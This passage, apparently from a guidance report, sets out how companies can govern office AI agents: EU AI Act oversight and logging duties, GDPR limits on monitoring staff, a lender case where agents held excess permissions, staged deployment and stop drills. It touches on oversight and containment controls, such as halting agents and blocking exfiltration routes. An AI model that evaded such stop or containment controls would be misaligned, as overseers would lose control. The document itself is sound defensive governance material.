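| 14 | Supplier, with some measures left to the company | Let people oversee the system and halt it, with stronger oversight for more autonomous systems |
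| 26 | Company | Follow the instructions for use and give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it |
| 26 | Company | Monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents |
| 26 | Company | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Employer | Tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work |

To meet the six-month rule, a company using ChatGPT for a high-risk task would have to download OpenAI's 30-day logs. The 90-day limit suggested earlier for prompts and tool results could also be too short if those records are part of the system's automatic log.

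Article 14 is another reason to avoid stop commands that depend on the model reading a message, because the overseer needs actual power to halt the system.

After a serious incident, according to the German engineering association VDE, the company has to notify the supplier first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it can't reach the supplier, it notifies the authority directly. For most companies that authority is national, even if the EU's AI Office supervises the supplier.

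Some duties already apply to ordinary office agents. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which is a weaker requirement than the original duty to ensure it. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the postponement doesn't cover transparency duties for suppliers of systems that interact directly with people. A company whose agent corresponds with clients should therefore ask how the supplier discloses to those clients that they are dealing with AI.

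### What an employer may log

Data protection law applies to the finance manager's errand even if the high-risk rules don't. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company to have a legal basis and a stated purpose for collecting personal data, and to collect only what is necessary for that purpose. An employee's consent is usually a weak basis, because people can't easily refuse their employer. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to employees' rights, the company must assess its impact before starting.

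Employers therefore can't freely reuse security logs to measure performance. The Commission's draft makes a similar distinction under the AI Act. An AI system that an employer uses only to protect company assets, or only to meet an outside legal duty, doesn't count as employee monitoring, but it does if the employer also uses it to judge how hard people work. A company that scores staff on their agents' activity could create both a data protection problem and a high-risk AI system.

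Advance notice to employees also matters. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an employee's private messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect the employee's privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go. Employees who have been told only that "the company may monitor its systems" may not expect a log containing every email their agent reads.

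National rules can be stricter. In Germany, a works council, which represents a company's employees, has a say over technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the clause that lets EU countries keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers. The same logging configuration may therefore not be lawful in every country where a company has staff.

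The AI Act doesn't override these limits, because its six-month minimum in Article 26 applies unless EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For the errand, the company could keep the record of the action, recipient and approval, and delete the text of the manager's other appointments much sooner.

### An audit finding without an attack

Guda and colleagues describe agents that checked the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. Before using them, the lender handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day and passed the rest to people. They weren't desktop agents, but they had a common problem with permissions.

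The agents used service accounts with far more access than any single case required, because the lender's identity system couldn't tie a credential to one task. Nobody had abused the extra access, but it still became an audit finding because the access review found no job role that justified it. The lender had to show that the agents couldn't exceed their assignment, and a log showing that they hadn't was not enough.

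An auditor could make the same finding about the finance manager's agent if the agent had full access to the manager's account. IT can prepare by comparing the agent's permissions with those it used over the past quarter, then removing or justifying the unused ones. Guda and colleagues go further, arguing that giving a high-risk system tools beyond those in its instructions would breach Article 26 even before any attack. That duty doesn't apply until December 2027, so regulators have yet to test the argument.

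Two other problems came from ordinary operations. The lender had logs of the agents' tool calls but couldn't match them to applicants' cases until it changed every tool to carry a case number. Internal audit found the agents were applying an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the new version was awaiting human approval, so the agents kept imposing the check. The paper describes this approval step as causing the delay but also as a remedy introduced after the failure, so the order of events is unclear.

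The paper shows that a company can fail an audit over access its agent has never used. The evidence comes from one deployment, described by people involved in it, and the audit records are confidential. The paper doesn't report how many permissions were excessive.

### NIST and the Singapore Consensus

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but its work on agent identity is at an early stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper from February, asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how companies should issue and revoke its keys. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* says the project aims to produce a practical guide based on commercially available products.

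The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). A conference session on 10 November covered NIST's next steps. For now, the concept paper gives companies useful questions but no requirements to check their agents against.

In the Singapore Consensus, drawn up after a meeting in May, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing agents:

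| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, resilience to attack, stability when several agents interact |
| Operation | Assurance while the agent runs, the ability to interrupt it, legibility, human oversight |

Bengio and colleagues divide responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, because none of them can make an agent safe alone. They note that practice is better established for some of the report's principles than for others, and that the behaviour of several agents working together remains a research problem. The report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries but no legal force. A company can use it mainly as a checklist for finding duties that it and its supplier have each left to the other.

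### Who is responsible for what

| Who | Decides | Must be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | What to ask for and which requests to approve | That the task belonged to their job |
| Accountable owner | Which tasks the agent may do, and with how much freedom | The agent's purpose, its legal class and the reason for each permission |
| IT | How to enforce those limits | That the settings match the owner's decision |
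| Security team | When to stop the agent | That alerts and stop controls work |
| Supplier | How the model, harness and default settings work | Which version ran, what changed and which faults it knows about |

An agent's owner should be a named person who understands the work it does. For an agent that prepares financial forecasts, this could be the finance director, because IT can restrict access to the forecast but can't judge how much a wrong figure would cost. The owner also has an interest in keeping the agent running, so the security team should be able to stop it without the owner's permission, and both should have to agree before it is restarted.

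The manager approved the agent's email to the client, which gave a time without a time zone. But the supplier had designed an approval screen that didn't show the client's local time, and the owner had accepted it. Disciplining the manager would leave that screen unchanged for the next person. The company could make the agent state the time zone in every external invitation, and the owner should check that someone has made this change.

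A contract should cover what the company can't control itself. The most useful terms are advance notice of changes to models and connectors, access to logs for long enough to investigate, and help during an incident. Without advance notice, the owner may not learn about a new model until the agent has used it to write to clients.

### Four stages of deployment

An agent can earn wider permissions in stages. The table shows how this might work for the finance manager's agent.

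| Stage | The agent's work | Evidence needed to enter | Drill to pass first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Lists free times and finds the new figures | The agent has an owner, a legal class and an inventory entry; staff have had notice; tests confirm that it can't write or send | Stop the agent and confirm that each service refuses its credentials |
| Drafts | Edits a copy of the forecast and writes an unsent email | The agent stayed within the approved folders, and its log matches the services' records | Stop it halfway through and find every unfinished item |
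| Reversible internal actions | Edits the real forecast | The error rate in drafts, before anyone corrected them, is below the owner's limit | Restore the workbook without losing a colleague's later edits |
| Limited external actions | Moves the client review and sends one approved email | Client drafts meet the owner's limit, and the recipient and attachment rules withstand attack tests | Send a wrong time to a test client, then detect and correct it |

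Moving the client review belongs in the last stage because it may notify the client immediately. IT should block outgoing routes even at the read-only stage, since a web request can carry data out.

To set a limit on errors, the owner can compare what the agent saves with what an error costs. Suppose the errand saves the manager 15 minutes, worth $15, and a wrong time costs $400. The agent breaks even at an error rate of 15/400, or 3.75%. If it completes *n* similar tasks without an error, the highest error rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

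1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

About 80 correct drafts would therefore be enough. If one contains an error, the agent needs about 125 drafts in total with no second error. Reviewers may also miss mistakes. If they notice only 60%, the company needs about 133 drafts with no detected error. The sample has to resemble the real work, since 80 meetings with London clients don't test how the agent handles New York time.

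The same method fails for rare disasters. If leaking the forecast would cost $100,000, the break-even rate is 0.015%, and the company would need about 20,000 clean tasks to support a claim that the agent leaks less often than that. No department will run a pilot that long. The company should instead test the control that prevents the leak. Testers should try to send a harmless file to a forbidden address, confirm that the mail service blocks it, and repeat the attempt through every other route the agent can use.

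### Changes that require a new review

Good results apply only to the agent that produced them, so changing the agent or how the company uses it can require a new review.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Return to drafts and repeat the tests |
| New connector, or a new write action in an old one | Start that function at read only |
| Different data, users or countries | Check permissions, data protection rules and staff agreements again |
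| Use in hiring, appraisal or work allocation | Stop that use until the owner has classified it |
| A new place where the agent runs | Repeat the containment and stop tests |
| An incident or a failed drill | Go back at least one stage |
| The owner's departure | Appoint a new owner or suspend the agent |

If the supplier updates the model every month, returning the agent to the drafting stage after each update could keep it there permanently. For small updates, the company could repeat a fixed set of difficult cases and require the full sample only if the results get worse. A quarterly review would catch changes the supplier didn't announce.

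### Costs and unapproved tools

The pilot itself can be cheap. Reviewing 80 drafts at a minute each costs $80 of the manager's time. Waiting usually costs more, as the model of processing time that Guda and colleagues propose makes clear:

average time = L + (1 − p) × W

The average time to complete a task is L + (1 − p)W, where L is the time the task takes automatically, p is the share of tasks that finish without a person, and W is the wait when someone has to step in. If a task takes five minutes and one in five waits three hours for approval, the average is 41 minutes. Doubling the agent's speed saves two and a half minutes, while halving the share that needs approval saves 18. The owner should therefore look first for approvals that never change an outcome.

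Some controls also save resources. Guda and colleagues calculate that a shared case number keeps the work of reconstructing a decision from growing with the size of the whole log, and that limiting an agent's tools helps keep it within the number of calls a service allows. They derived these benefits mathematically and didn't measure them in the deployment.

The main objection to heavy controls is that they drive employees to tools the company can't see. An employee who faces a three-month wait for permission can paste a forecast into a personal account in a minute. This is a good argument against slow decisions and needless approvals, but a weaker one against limits that employees rarely notice, such as a rule that the agent can email only the client.

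A company can reduce the temptation to use unapproved agents by opening the first two stages of deployment to most staff quickly, using standard policies for common tasks, and promising a decision on wider access within a fixed number of days. To check whether a new restriction leads more staff to use unapproved agents, it can compare the number IT finds before and after the restriction, although better detection would also raise that number.

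People whose work doesn't fit the standard policy also need a way to get it done. In the finance study, about one in nine applicants couldn't use the automated process because they had only one working contact channel, and the lender decided that an alternative would cost too much. Office workers whom the policy doesn't accommodate can use another agent. If the policy keeps stopping the finance manager's agent because some figures are in a second folder, the owner should consider adding that folder before the manager switches to a tool that doesn't require permission.
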